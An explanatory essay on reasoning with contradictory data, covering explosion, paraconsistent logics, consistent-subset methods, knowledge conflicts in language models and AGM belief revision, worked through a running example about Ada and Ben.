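# How learning systems should represent and revise beliefs drawn from inconsistent data

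## Why is contradictory data a problem for a reasoner?

A system that learns from many sources will eventually take in claims that cannot all be true. In paraconsistent logics, a contradiction does not prove every claim, so a reasoner can keep conflicting claims and still draw sensible conclusions. The theory of belief revision is about what to give up when new information conflicts with old. Probability theory and learning theory offer alternatives to both, and more recently researchers have tested how neural networks handle conflicting facts.

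Conflicts of this kind are common even in carefully edited text. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia. Their search tool flagged 44, and a manual check confirmed that 23 (3.3% of the sample) contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. This is a lower bound because the tool misses some contradictions. The problem is worse on the open web: Liu and Roth's (2025) survey, *Conflicts in Texts*, cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence.

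### Four sentences and an explosion

Suppose somebody enters four sentences into a question-answering system:

- N: Ada studied at Northfield.
- ¬N: Ada did not study at Northfield.
- N→E: If Ada studied at Northfield, she is an engineer.
- L: Ben was born in Lima.

The sign ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then". N and ¬N came from different sources and nobody noticed the clash. Most people would think that Ada's profession is now in some doubt and that Ben's birthplace has nothing to do with the matter. In classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks, things go otherwise. Let Q be any sentence at all, for instance that Ben was born in Oslo, and read ∨ as "or":

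1. N (given)
2. N ∨ Q (from line 1, since an "or" sentence is true as soon as one side is)
3. ¬N (given)
4. Q (from lines 2 and 3, since one of the two holds and it is not N)

The derivation works for any sentence Q. If Q is ¬L, the system proves that Ben was not born in Lima, although it also holds L. It will answer yes to every question and to its opposite, which makes it useless. Logicians use "explosion" for the rule that every sentence follows from a contradiction, and they call a theory that contains every sentence "trivial". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, though it is now usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis.

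The definition of validity gives a shorter explanation of why classical logic has this feature. An argument is classically valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. No possible situation makes N and ¬N both true, so any argument with both as premises is valid, whatever its conclusion.

Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to reject part of the argument for it. MacFarlane (2016), in the lecture notes *Relevance Logic*, lists the options that logicians have tried. One can reject disjunction introduction, the move from N to N ∨ Q, or disjunctive syllogism, the move from N ∨ Q and ¬N to Q. One can also accept each step but deny that the steps chain together, which means giving up the transitivity of entailment. Each option has a drawback. Rejecting disjunctive syllogism, for example, means giving up the ordinary way of reasoning by elimination. Any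 logic that blocks explosion is called paraconsistent.

One reply is that nobody reasons like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* repeats an illustration by the philosopher Mark Colyvan. Early set theory contained a contradiction, Russell's paradox, from which the Riemann hypothesis follows by explosion, yet no mathematician ever offered that as a proof. Gilbert Harman, whose argument MacFarlane sets out, gave the reply a principled basis, arguing that working out what follows from premises is a different activity from changing one's mind. Someone who believes that trees must shed their leaves every year to live, and that pines do not shed theirs, should give up one of those beliefs rather than conclude that pines die within the year.

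Harman is surely right about people, but the advice assumes that the reasoner has noticed the contradiction and can tell which half to drop, and neither is guaranteed. The logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that draws inferences from a large store of data, some of which conflict because of typing mistakes or because they came from different sources. No general algorithm can find every hidden contradiction in such a store, at least if its language includes "every" and "some". Deductive logic alone also does not settle which belief to drop, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* treats as the central problem of belief revision.

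Sometimes it is not even clear that a reasoner should give up any of its conflicting beliefs. In the preface paradox, an author who has researched each claim in a long book believes all of them, but also believes, from experience with long books, that at least one is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each has good support, and deleting any particular one would be arbitrary.

### Why sources disagree

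Data can contain both N and ¬N for quite different reasons. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 search queries with their results and had expert annotators label why the results disagreed, if they did. They found four reasons, each with its own appropriate response.

| Reason | How it could produce N and ¬N | A query from Cattan and colleagues | Appropriate response | Queries |
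|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A clerk confused two files | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? (One page gives the date of the finale.) | Disregard the wrong source | 5 |
| Change over time | One page predates Ada's enrolment | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? (35, 37 or 38) | Prefer the latest information | 62 |
| Ambiguity | There are two Adas, or two Northfields | What does CI mean in the police? (Confidential informant or circle inspector) | Give both answers, without staging a debate | 115 |
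| Real dispute | Two biographers read patchy records differently | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Report the sides neutrally | 115 |

In the other 161 cases the results agreed. The counts depend on which queries the researchers chose, so they do not show how often each reason occurs on the web. The count of five for error is probably too low, because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Over half of the Wikipedia inconsistencies that Semnani and colleagues classified were mismatched numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a year. Many of these look like simple mistakes.

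Ambiguity and change over time differ from error and dispute because the contradictions they produce disappear when the sentences are written out in full. "Ada had not studied at Northfield by 2015" is compatible with "Ada had studied there by 2020", just as one George Washington was a president and another, born in 1907, was a jazz trombonist. A reasoner needs to record these details, and if it deletes one of the two sentences instead, it loses a true statement. An error produces a real contradiction, though checking the records may remove it. In a real dispute, the available evidence does not settle the question, and for some questions, such as whether humans are fundamentally good, perhaps no evidence could. *ConflictBank* (2024), another collection of conflicting claims, covers misinformation, change over time and words with several meanings, but not dispute.

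Telling the reasons apart is difficult. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested a range of models on 406 of the same queries, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, picked the right category 70% of the time. Better performance would be useful, because supplying the correct category in Cattan and colleagues' experiments raised the share of appropriate responses by about 24 percentage points.

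### Storing, detecting, resolving

Storing N and ¬N, noticing that they contradict each other, and deciding between them are separate tasks, and a system can do one without the others. A spreadsheet can store both sentences without trouble because it draws no inferences. Storing both becomes a problem only when the system also reasons. The aim then is to keep both claims, preferably with a note of each one's source, without letting the contradiction affect what the system concludes about Ben.

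A contradiction between N and ¬N is trivial to detect because one sentence is simply the negation of the other. But suppose the system held N, N→E and ¬E. Any two of these are compatible and only the three together are not, so comparing sentences in pairs would never reveal the conflict. In ordinary prose, contradictions also have to be searched for. A fact-checker who assumes that an encyclopedia is consistent can stop at the first passage that supports a claim. Someone looking for inconsistencies has to keep reading, and can never quite establish that there are none. When Semnani and colleagues tested automatic detectors on facts from Wikipedia, the best reached an AUROC of 75.1%. This is the chance that the detector ranks a contradicted fact above an uncontradicted one, and guessing would score 50%.

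To resolve a contradiction, the system must choose which claim to drop. If it drops N rather than ¬N, it loses its only ground for calling Ada an engineer. It should keep L in either case. A program can also resolve conflicts without detecting them, for example by always answering from the newest record, but it will be wrong whenever that record is mistaken.

### Four ways to hold a belief

How hard these tasks are depends on the form in which the reasoner holds its beliefs. The simplest form is a list of sentences. The four sentences about Ada and Ben make up a belief base, a set of sentences held in their own right. Adding everything that follows logically from them produces a belief set. Under classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence of the language, so the Ada example generates the same belief set as any other contradiction. What the conflict was about can therefore be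 recovered from the belief base but not from the belief set.

Another form uses possible worlds, which are complete specifications of whatever is relevant. If only N, E and L matter, there are eight worlds. N→E rules out two of them, and L rules out half of the remaining six, which leaves three. In the first, Ada studied at Northfield and is an engineer. In the second, she did not study there but is an engineer. In the third, she did not study there and is not an engineer. Accepting both N and ¬N would leave no worlds at all. It helps to rank the worlds by plausibility and believe whatever holds in all the most plausible ones that fit the evidence. If the first world ranks highest and the other two tie, the reasoner believes N and E. If it later accepts ¬N, only the two tied worlds remain, so it still believes L but no longer has a settled belief about E.

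Beliefs can also come in degrees, called credences when expressed as probabilities. A reasoner whose credence in N is 0.7 must have credence 0.3 in ¬N, but this doesn't commit it to every sentence, as accepting both would in classical logic. If it is certain of N→E, its credence in E must be at least 0.7, because E holds in every world with nonzero probability where N holds. The reasoner must now decide how much weight each source deserves rather than which sentence to delete, and that may be no easier.

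Finally, there are the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds to an input. Nobody has written a sentence, a ranking of worlds or a credence in N into them, so an engineer can't look up an entry for N and delete it.

### What a language model is

Most of the relevant experiments concern large language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that a language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "so long and thanks for" it might give 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its context is the text it works from, including the user's question, any documents supplied and the answer so far. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion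 parameters, nearly all of them weights. Pretraining sets these parameters by having the model predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the right token more probable. The model learns facts as well as grammar this way, since learning who wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it predict the end of a sentence about the book's author.

The computation runs through a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

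h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention part consists of several attention heads which, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes, operate in parallel and each add their own contribution. Heads can bring in information from earlier positions, whereas the feed-forward part works only on the position at hand, a division of labour that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) also sets out. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into next-token probabilities.

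An answer about Ada can therefore draw on both the context and the model's stored knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights alone. If a page in the context mentions Northfield, attention heads can carry that information forward to where the answer begins. Without such a page, the model has only its stored knowledge. The context and stored knowledge may disagree, which is one kind of knowledge conflict. In an example from Liu and Roth, the context names Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services, while the model's stored answer is Andy Jassy. Conflicts can also arise within the context or within stored knowledge. Changing the context does not change the weights, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of text, does, so its effects carry over to every later conversation.

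The probability a model gives to "Northfield" after "Ada studied at" depends partly on where the model "thinks" Ada went and partly on whether the sentence was going to continue with "the" or "a", so one should not read next-token probabilities as credences. For now, "the model believes P" means that the model has a stable disposition to answer and reason as if P were true. This is close to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), that a person who believes P is inclined to do what would get them what they want, provided that P and the rest of their beliefs are true.

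Under this definition, a model must do more than repeat a sentence to believe it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a model on documents that gave the usual baking temperature for cakes as 450°F instead of the correct 350°F. They then tested whether the model used the false figure when writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to that figure when a second model argued against it. They also compared the model's internal representation of the false claim with those of true statements, which goes beyond dispositions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also consider internal representations, and propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the criteria for calling one belief-like.

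There is some evidence that capable models' dispositions are stable enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test. They used one group of answers to infer a single number for each case, the supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other group. The predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. They leave open whether this amounts to belief in the philosophical sense.

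## How can a logic stop a contradiction from proving everything?

Logicians have blocked explosion by adding truth values, adding a symbol for consistency, dividing up the premises, or making some rules of inference provisional. In the Ada and Ben example, all four methods keep the system from concluding that Ben was born in Oslo. They differ in what the system may still conclude about Ada, and sometimes about Ben.

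Classical logic treats N→E as shorthand for ¬N ∨ E, "either Ada did not study at Northfield or she is an engineer". The examples below use this reading of "if" unless they mention another.

### Sentences that are both true and false

In classical logic every sentence is either true or false. LP, which takes its name from Priest's *The logic of paradox* (1979), has three values: true only (t), false only (f), and both true and false (b). The usual rules for "not", "or" and "and" (written ∧) still fix the value of a compound sentence. Suppose A is t and B is b. Both are true, so A∧B is true. But B is also false, so A∧B is false as well, and its value is b. The other cases work the same way:

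| A | ¬A | A∧B when B is t | when B is b | when B is f | A∨B when B is t | when B is b | when B is f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | f | t | b | f | t | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | f | t | b | b |
| f | t | f | f | f | t | b | f |

An argument is valid in LP if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are. Both t and b count as at least true, and logicians call them the designated values. An argument is invalid if some assignment of values makes every premise t or b and the conclusion f.

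For the Ada example, let N be b, L be t and E be f. Then ¬N and ¬N ∨ E are both b, so all four premises are at least true. E is not, so it does not follow from them. ¬L is f, so it does not follow either, and the same goes for "Ben was born in Oslo" if that is also f. L does follow because it is a premise, so the system can now assert that Ben was born in Lima without also denying it.

The twelfth-century derivation of an arbitrary Q fails at its last step, disjunctive syllogism. If N is b and Q is f, then N ∨ Q and ¬N each have the value b, so this step infers a sentence that is only false from two that are at least true. The logician J. Michael Dunn used to justify the step to students by saying that either N or Q is true and that, given ¬N, it cannot be N. A student (using p for N) shouted back, "But p was the true one – look again at your assumption," as Dunn recalled in a 1969 talk printed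 in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* (Omori and Wansing, 2019).

Other logics lose E for the same reason LP does. The premises include ¬N, which already implies ¬N ∨ E, so the rule about Northfield graduates adds nothing to them. If E followed from the premises, it would follow from N and ¬N alone, and so would any other sentence by the same reasoning. A logic can derive E without letting the contradiction prove everything only by reading "if" differently, rejecting the step from ¬N to ¬N ∨ E, or not letting a reasoner use conclusions as premises for further steps.

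### What somebody has told the computer

The computer that Belnap had in mind also has gaps in its data, which calls for a fourth value, n, for sentences that are neither true nor false. Belnap gave the four values a modest reading, which *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) also sets out. They record what somebody has told the computer about a sentence: only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or nothing. Dunn had already supplied the rules in a 1966 dissertation, by treating truth and falsity as separate questions:

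- ¬A is true if A is false, and false if A is true.
- A∧B is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.
- A∨B is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.

These are the classical rules without the assumption that every sentence is true or false but not both. As Priest (2008) shows in *An Introduction to Non-Classical Logic*, banning the value n gives LP. Banning b instead makes explosion valid again, because no assignment then makes N and ¬N both true. Banning both values gives classical logic.

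The computer in the Ada example has reports that N is true and that N is false, only reports that L is true, and no direct reports about E. So N is b, L is t and E is n. These values make all the premises at least true but not E, so E does not follow from them. They also suggest sensible answers for a user: the reports about Northfield conflict, Ben was born in Lima, and there is no information on Ada's profession.

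Some combinations give odd results, though. Suppose nobody has told the computer whether Ada is married. "Ada studied at Northfield and is married" is then false only, because somebody has denied the first half and nobody has asserted the second. You might expect a disputed claim joined to an unknown one to be disputed or unknown.

Belnap's reading also helps separate paraconsistency from dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. Priest is its best-known defender. The standard example is the sentence "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is not true, and not true if it is. On the usual view, dialetheists need a paraconsistent logic because otherwise they would have to accept every sentence. But one can use such a logic without being a dialetheist. The computer has conflicting reports about whether Ada went to Northfield, even though she either did or did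 not. Omori and Wansing note that Belnap and Dunn both resisted the dialetheist reading of the value b.

A more serious problem concerns Ben. Add a fifth sentence to the example:

- L→P: If Ben was born in Lima, he was born in Peru.

In LP, it does not follow that Ben was born in Peru, even though nobody has contradicted anything about him. Let N and L both be b and let P be f. Then ¬L ∨ P is b, so every premise is at least true, but P is false. An inference is valid in LP only if it holds under every possible assignment, including those with contradictions that nobody has reported, so the reasoner loses a safe inference. The four-valued logic has the same defect.

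One remedy is a stronger "if". Priest describes a logic called RM3, which keeps the three values but makes A→B "false only" whenever A is at least true and B is "false only". P then follows from L and L→P. E follows too, because N is at least true and ¬N no longer implies N→E. "Ben was born in Oslo" still doesn't follow. The relevant logics that Belnap developed with Alan Ross Anderson also have a conditional that allows these steps. They start from the idea that premises must be relevant to the conclusion, and a conditional can be a logical truth in them only if its two halves share a sentence letter.

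It is debatable whether getting E back is good. E, the conclusion that Ada is an engineer, depends entirely on the claim that she studied at Northfield, which somebody has denied, and E alone doesn't show that the claim is disputed.

### Marking sentences as consistent

Newton da Costa, a Brazilian logician whose dissertation dates from 1963, wanted to keep classical reasoning wherever nothing had gone wrong. His work led to the logics of formal inconsistency, which use an operator ∘ to mark sentences as consistent, so ∘A means that A is consistent. In these logics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them, A and ¬A do not always imply B, but ∘A, A and ¬A together always do. A contradiction about A therefore doesn't prove everything unless A has also been asserted to be consistent.

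In da Costa's system C1, ∘A is an abbreviation of ¬(A ∧ ¬A), "not both A and not-A". Classical logic accepts this for every A. Da Costa could not, because every sentence would then carry the mark automatically and explosion would return. (LP can accept it for every A, since it does not use the formula as a licence for explosion.)

Suppose an engineer marks L as consistent. The inference about Ben now goes through:

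1. Either ¬L or P (given, since this is what L→P abbreviates).
2. If P, there is nothing left to show.
3. If ¬L, then ∘L, L and ¬L together imply everything, including P.
4. So P in either case.

The proof puts explosion to good use, as a way of dismissing a possibility that the mark rules out. Without a mark on N, the same argument does not reach E. (C1 also has a conditional of its own that obeys modus ponens, the rule that takes one from A and A→B to B. If N→E uses that conditional, E follows as it does in RM3.)

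The method depends on correct marks. If the engineer marks N by mistake, the example explodes again. Marking every sentence whose negation is absent from the database would also be unwise. If the premises are N, N→E and ¬E, with marks on N and E, the system derives E, which contradicts ¬E, and can then prove anything. Marks are safest on sentences that somebody has checked independently.

A similar device works for Belnap's computer. In *Four-valued logics of truth, non-falsity, exact truth, and material equivalence*, Přenosil (2021) points out that the user of such a database surely wants to distinguish a sentence with only supporting information from one with information on both sides. Ordinary Belnap–Dunn logic counts both as true, so Přenosil studies logics that also handle "exact truth", meaning truth without falsity. If L is exactly true, ¬L is not true, so if ¬L ∨ P is true, P must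 be true, and the reasoner can draw its conclusion about Peru. *On a four-valued logic of formal inconsistency and formal underterminedness* (2022) combines the two traditions more directly by expanding Belnap and Dunn's logic into one of da Costa's kind.

### Dividing up the premises

It is also possible to leave classical logic alone and change what one applies it to. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 that a reasoner should work from maximal consistent subsets of its premises. These are consistent sets to which one cannot add any further premise without creating a contradiction. The Ada example, with the sentence about Peru included, has two:

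- N, N→E, L, L→P
- ¬N, N→E, L, L→P

The subset with N implies that Ada is an engineer, but the subset with ¬N doesn't imply either that she is or that she isn't. Both subsets imply that Ben was born in Lima, and therefore in Peru.

A credulous reasoner accepts whatever follows from at least one subset. It concludes N, ¬N, E, L and P, but not N∧¬N, since no consistent subset implies that. It must also avoid using its conclusions together as premises in classical logic, because N and ¬N together imply every statement. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what follows from every subset. It concludes L and P and suspends judgement on N, ¬N and E, which is close to what most people would do. It still accepts N→E, so it will conclude E if somebody later establishes N.

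Unfortunately the result depends on how the sentences happen to be written down. Suppose the person entering the data had typed "Ada studied at Northfield and Ben was born in Lima" as a single sentence, N∧L, instead of two. The subsets become:

- N∧L, N→E, L→P
- ¬N, N→E, L→P

The subset with ¬N no longer contains any information about Ben's birthplace, so a dispute about Ada makes a sceptical reasoner give up L, and P with it. In LP the change makes no difference, because N∧L is at least true only if L is at least true.

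This sensitivity has some merit. If N and L come from the same informant, a mistake about Ada might be a reason to distrust what the informant said about Ben. But the method gives the same answer when a clerk joined two unrelated facts to save a line, so anyone who uses it has to decide carefully what counts as one premise. If a single premise contradicts itself, as N∧¬N∧L does, no consistent subset can contain it, so even a credulous reasoner would lose L.

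Preservationism, which Raymond Jennings and Peter Schotch developed, avoids part of the trouble. It divides the premises into the smallest possible number of consistent groups, here two, and accepts a conclusion if every such division has a group that implies it. N∧L is always in one of the groups, so L is still accepted. But L and L→P may be in different groups, and then neither group implies P.

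Complete separation can also be too strict. In Bryson Brown and Graham Priest's reconstruction, the early calculus treats an infinitesimal dx first as nonzero and then as zero. To find the slope of x², one divides 2x·dx + dx² by dx, which requires dx to be nonzero, and gets 2x + dx. Setting dx to zero then gives 2x. Brown and Priest's method, which they call "chunk and permeate", puts the two assumptions in separate compartments and lets only certain results, such as 2x + dx, pass from one to the other.

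When sources differ in quality, a reasoner can favor some subsets over others. Roos (2024) ranks the premises by reliability in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, a reworded version of a 1992 paper. The reasoner goes through the premises from most to least reliable and accepts each one that is consistent with those already accepted. If N ranks above ¬N, only the subset with N remains, and E follows. If nobody knows how the two compare, the reasoner tries every ranking that fits what it knows and accepts only the conclusions that all those rankings support.

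This procedure can accept a premise that contradicts a more reliable one if it has already rejected the more reliable one. Suppose a reliable register shows that Ada has a doctorate, a less reliable web page states that she has no doctorate and never studied at Northfield, and a still less reliable acquaintance says that she did study there. The reasoner rejects the web page's statement because it contradicts the register, and can then accept the acquaintance's claim, which the web page would otherwise have overruled.

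### Reasoning classically until a contradiction turns up

Contradictions are exceptions in most databases, so giving up disjunctive syllogism everywhere because of them seems wasteful. Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens and colleagues in Ghent developed, let the reasoner use the rule provisionally. Each logic has a core of rules that always hold, a list of abnormalities (usually contradictions of the form A∧¬A) that the reasoner assumes are absent until they appear, and a strategy that determines which conclusions to withdraw when one does.

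In the Ada example, the reasoner infers P from L and ¬L ∨ P, on the condition that the premises do not imply L∧¬L. It infers E from N and ¬N ∨ E, on the same condition for N. Since the premises do imply N∧¬N, the reasoner must withdraw E, but it can keep P without anyone having marked L as consistent beforehand.

The provisos do more work when the contradiction is hidden. Suppose the premises are N, ¬N ∨ E, ¬E and E ∨ M, where M stands for "Ada is a musician". This adapts an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

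1. M (from ¬E and E ∨ M, provided that E is not contradictory)
2. E (from N and ¬N ∨ E, provided that N is not contradictory)
3. E∧¬E (from line 2 and the premise ¬E)

Line 3 undermines the proviso on line 1, so the reasoner withdraws M. It does so after working out more of what it already held, without any new information. Line 3 is also provisional, because it depends on line 2. The premises establish for certain only that either N or E is contradictory, so a cautious strategy suspends both E and M as conclusions.

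The drawback is that it may be hard to tell whether a conclusion is final. In richer languages, there may be no procedure guaranteed to confirm in finitely many steps that a conclusion will stand. A system that has to answer now must therefore be prepared to retract its answer later, even if it receives no new information.

Priest has a similar logic that uses only the LP assignments with no more contradictions than the premises require. N has to be b but L does not, so P follows and E does not. Beall (2012), in *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, argues that this logic either is plainly unsuitable as the universal logic Priest takes it to be or has no clear role. This is a problem for Priest's larger programme, but a database designer can use the logic without believing that it governs all reasoning.

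The table shows which conclusions each method allows, and the last column gives the result for L when someone enters N and L as the single sentence N∧L.

| Method | N, ¬N | E (Ada is an engineer) | L (Ben: Lima) | P (Ben: Peru) | Ben: Oslo | L, if entered as N∧L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LP and Belnap–Dunn | Both | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
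| Formal inconsistency, with L marked | Both | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consistent subsets, sceptical | Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Consistent subsets, credulous | Both, kept apart | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adaptive logic | Both | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### Are these logics too weak?

People use disjunctive syllogism all the time, as in "You are either at home or at work, you are not at home, so you are at work." Priest considers the objection that a logic without this rule cannot account for such reasoning, and replies that the inference may be legitimate without being valid in every case. It fails only when one of the sentences involved is both true and false, and most situations are not like that. Priest compares the rule to the principle that a collection is larger than any part of it that leaves something out. That principle fails for infinite collections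 (there are as many even numbers as whole numbers), but people still use it for finite ones, where it holds.

The reply is fair, but a computer running plain LP cannot use it, because LP cannot express that a situation is consistent. The logics of formal inconsistency let someone add that information as a premise, and adaptive logics assume it by default. If the premises are in fact consistent, such an adaptive logic gives every classical conclusion. The objection therefore counts against LP as a working logic for databases, but much less against paraconsistent logic in general. Classical logic's greater strength is also of little use once the premises contain a contradiction, because every statement then follows from them.

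Another worry is that the negation symbol in these logics no longer means "not". In the opening half of Smiley and Priest's *Can Contradictions Be True?* (1993), Timothy Smiley gives the example "In Australia, the winter is in the summer". If putting a symbol in front of a true sentence can produce another true sentence, the symbol may mean "in Australia" rather than "not". Smiley holds that accepting ¬A commits a person to rejecting A, which Priest denies. Smiley also thinks a system by Rescher and Robert Brandom fails to deliver what it promised, which was worlds where A and ¬A both hold and the connectives keep their familiar meanings. To get these worlds, Rescher and Brandom had to replace the ordinary rules for "not" and "and" with new ones of six subclauses each.

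This is a good objection to someone who asserts both N and ¬N as plain truths. It has less force against Belnap's computer, where ¬N records that an informant denied N, because an informant can deny something without the computer rejecting it. But this also means that if the computer reports ¬N, the user has not yet learned whether to stop believing N.

### Does the conflict stay unresolved?

Most of these systems leave the contradiction unresolved. In LP and Belnap's logic, N keeps the value "both" indefinitely, and a sceptical reasoner takes no view on N. Somebody deciding whether to hire Ada as an engineer needs a more definite answer.

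Still, the logic can narrow the search for the error. From N, N→E and ¬E, LP derives that either N or E is contradictory and implicates nothing else, so a person checking the records can leave Ben's alone. Classical logic would implicate every sentence in the database equally. The system also has to answer questions before anyone has cleaned up the data. Where the sources genuinely disagree, suspending judgement may even be the right final answer.

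Roos's ranking orders the sentences by reliability, so it can be used to choose between N and ¬N. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) instead adds a layer of degrees of belief over the four values, and some logicians have built theories of belief revision on a paraconsistent base. Without any ranking or weighting, N and ¬N are symmetric, so any choice between them would be arbitrary.

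## When new information contradicts old beliefs, which should go?

The standard theory of belief revision gives priority to whichever claim arrived last. An agent that believed N and then learns ¬N must accept ¬N and decide what else to give up. The theory is called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published *On the logic of theory change* in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes. The problem is similar there, since repealing a rule has no effect if the rest of the code still implies it.

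Suppose an agent believes N, N→E and L, and that Ada's time at Northfield is its only reason for thinking she is an engineer. It then learns ¬N. AGM represents its beliefs by a belief set K, which contains all their logical consequences. Nobody draws every consequence of what they believe, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read a belief set as what someone is committed to believing. If Cn(…) stands for the consequences of the sentences in the brackets, K is Cn(N, N→E, L). An agent can change K in three ways:

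- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction removes p. The result, K÷p, is a part of K that does not imply p.
- Revision, K\*p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the whole consistent.

Expanding K by ¬N would produce an explosion, so the agent has to make room first. The Levi identity defines revision accordingly:

K\*p = (K÷¬p)+p

To revise by ¬N, the agent first contracts by N (equivalent to ¬¬N), which is the only difficult step, and then adds ¬N.

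### Choosing what to keep

Deleting N alone is not enough. K contains E, and it also contains E→N, because in classical logic N implies "if E then N". An agent that kept both would infer N again, so it has to drop at least one of them.

AGM starts from the remainders of K, which are the subsets of K that do not imply N but would if the agent put back any other member of K. If the language contains only N, E and L, there are four remainders, one for each combination of E and L being true or false when N is false. K contains N↔E and N↔L (where ↔ means "if and only if") because the agent believes N, E and L.

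| The remainder consists of everything that follows from | After adding ¬N, the agent believes that |
|---|---|
| E and L | Ada is an engineer and Ben was born in Lima |
| N↔E and L | Ada is not an engineer and Ben was born in Lima |
| E and N↔L | Ada is an engineer and Ben was not born in Lima |
| N↔E and N↔L | Ada is not an engineer and Ben was not born in Lima |

Keeping a whole remainder loses as little as possible, but it leaves the agent with far too many beliefs. After adding ¬N, the agent would believe either that Ada is married or that she isn't, even if it previously had no idea. Keeping only what all the remainders share discards too much, because once the agent adds ¬N, it believes only ¬N and its consequences.

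The solution in the 1985 paper, partial meet contraction, lies between these extremes. A selection function γ picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps what they have in common. If K⊥p is the set of remainders, then

K÷p = ⋂γ(K⊥p)

If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders and K stays as it is. Suppose γ picks the two remainders that contain L, which share L, N→E and their consequences. After adding ¬N, the agent still believes that Ben was born in Lima and has no view on Ada's profession, which seems right. If γ picks only the remainder generated by E and L, the agent still believes that Ada is an engineer, and this is also a partial meet revision.

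### The six postulates

One can also approach the problem from the other end, by listing conditions that any reasonable revision should meet. AGM has six basic ones.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K\*p = Cn(K\*p) | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ K\*p | The agent accepts the new claim |
| Inclusion | K\*p ⊆ K+p | The agent adds nothing beyond what its old beliefs and the new claim jointly imply |
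| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K\*p = K+p | If the new claim does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent simply adds it |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K\*p | Only a self-contradictory claim can make the agent inconsistent |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K\*p = K\*q | The wording of the new claim makes no difference |

The representation theorem connects the two approaches by showing that an operation satisfies the six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet revision for some selection function. *Belief Revision in a Nutshell* (Testa, 2024) outlines the proof. It follows almost directly from the construction that partial meet revisions satisfy the postulates. The proof of the converse starts with any operation that satisfies them and defines γ to pick those remainders in K⊥p that contain everything K shares with K\*¬p. It then shows that γ is a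 proper selection function and generates the original operation. *Belief Revision Theory* contains computer-checked proofs of all the theorems in the 1985 paper.

Anyone who accepts the six postulates is therefore committed to partial meet revision, and vice versa. But the postulates are very weak when new information conflicts with old beliefs. If p contradicts K, then K+p contains every sentence, so Inclusion rules nothing out, and Vacuity does not apply. The other four place no condition on which old beliefs survive. If an agent's selection function picks only the remainder generated by E and N↔L, then learning that Ada did not study at Northfield will lead it to conclude that Ben was not born in Lima, which violates none of the six postulates.

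### Ranking worlds and ranking sentences

The basic postulates also let an agent choose by different standards on different occasions. If it is told ¬N, it might suspend judgement on E and keep L. If it is told ¬N∧L, it might conclude E, even though it would have believed L anyway after being told ¬N. Two supplementary postulates forbid this. Together they require that if q is compatible with K\*p, then K\*(p∧q) = (K\*p)+q. A revision satisfies all eight postulates exactly when its selection function always picks the best remainders according to a single transitive ranking.

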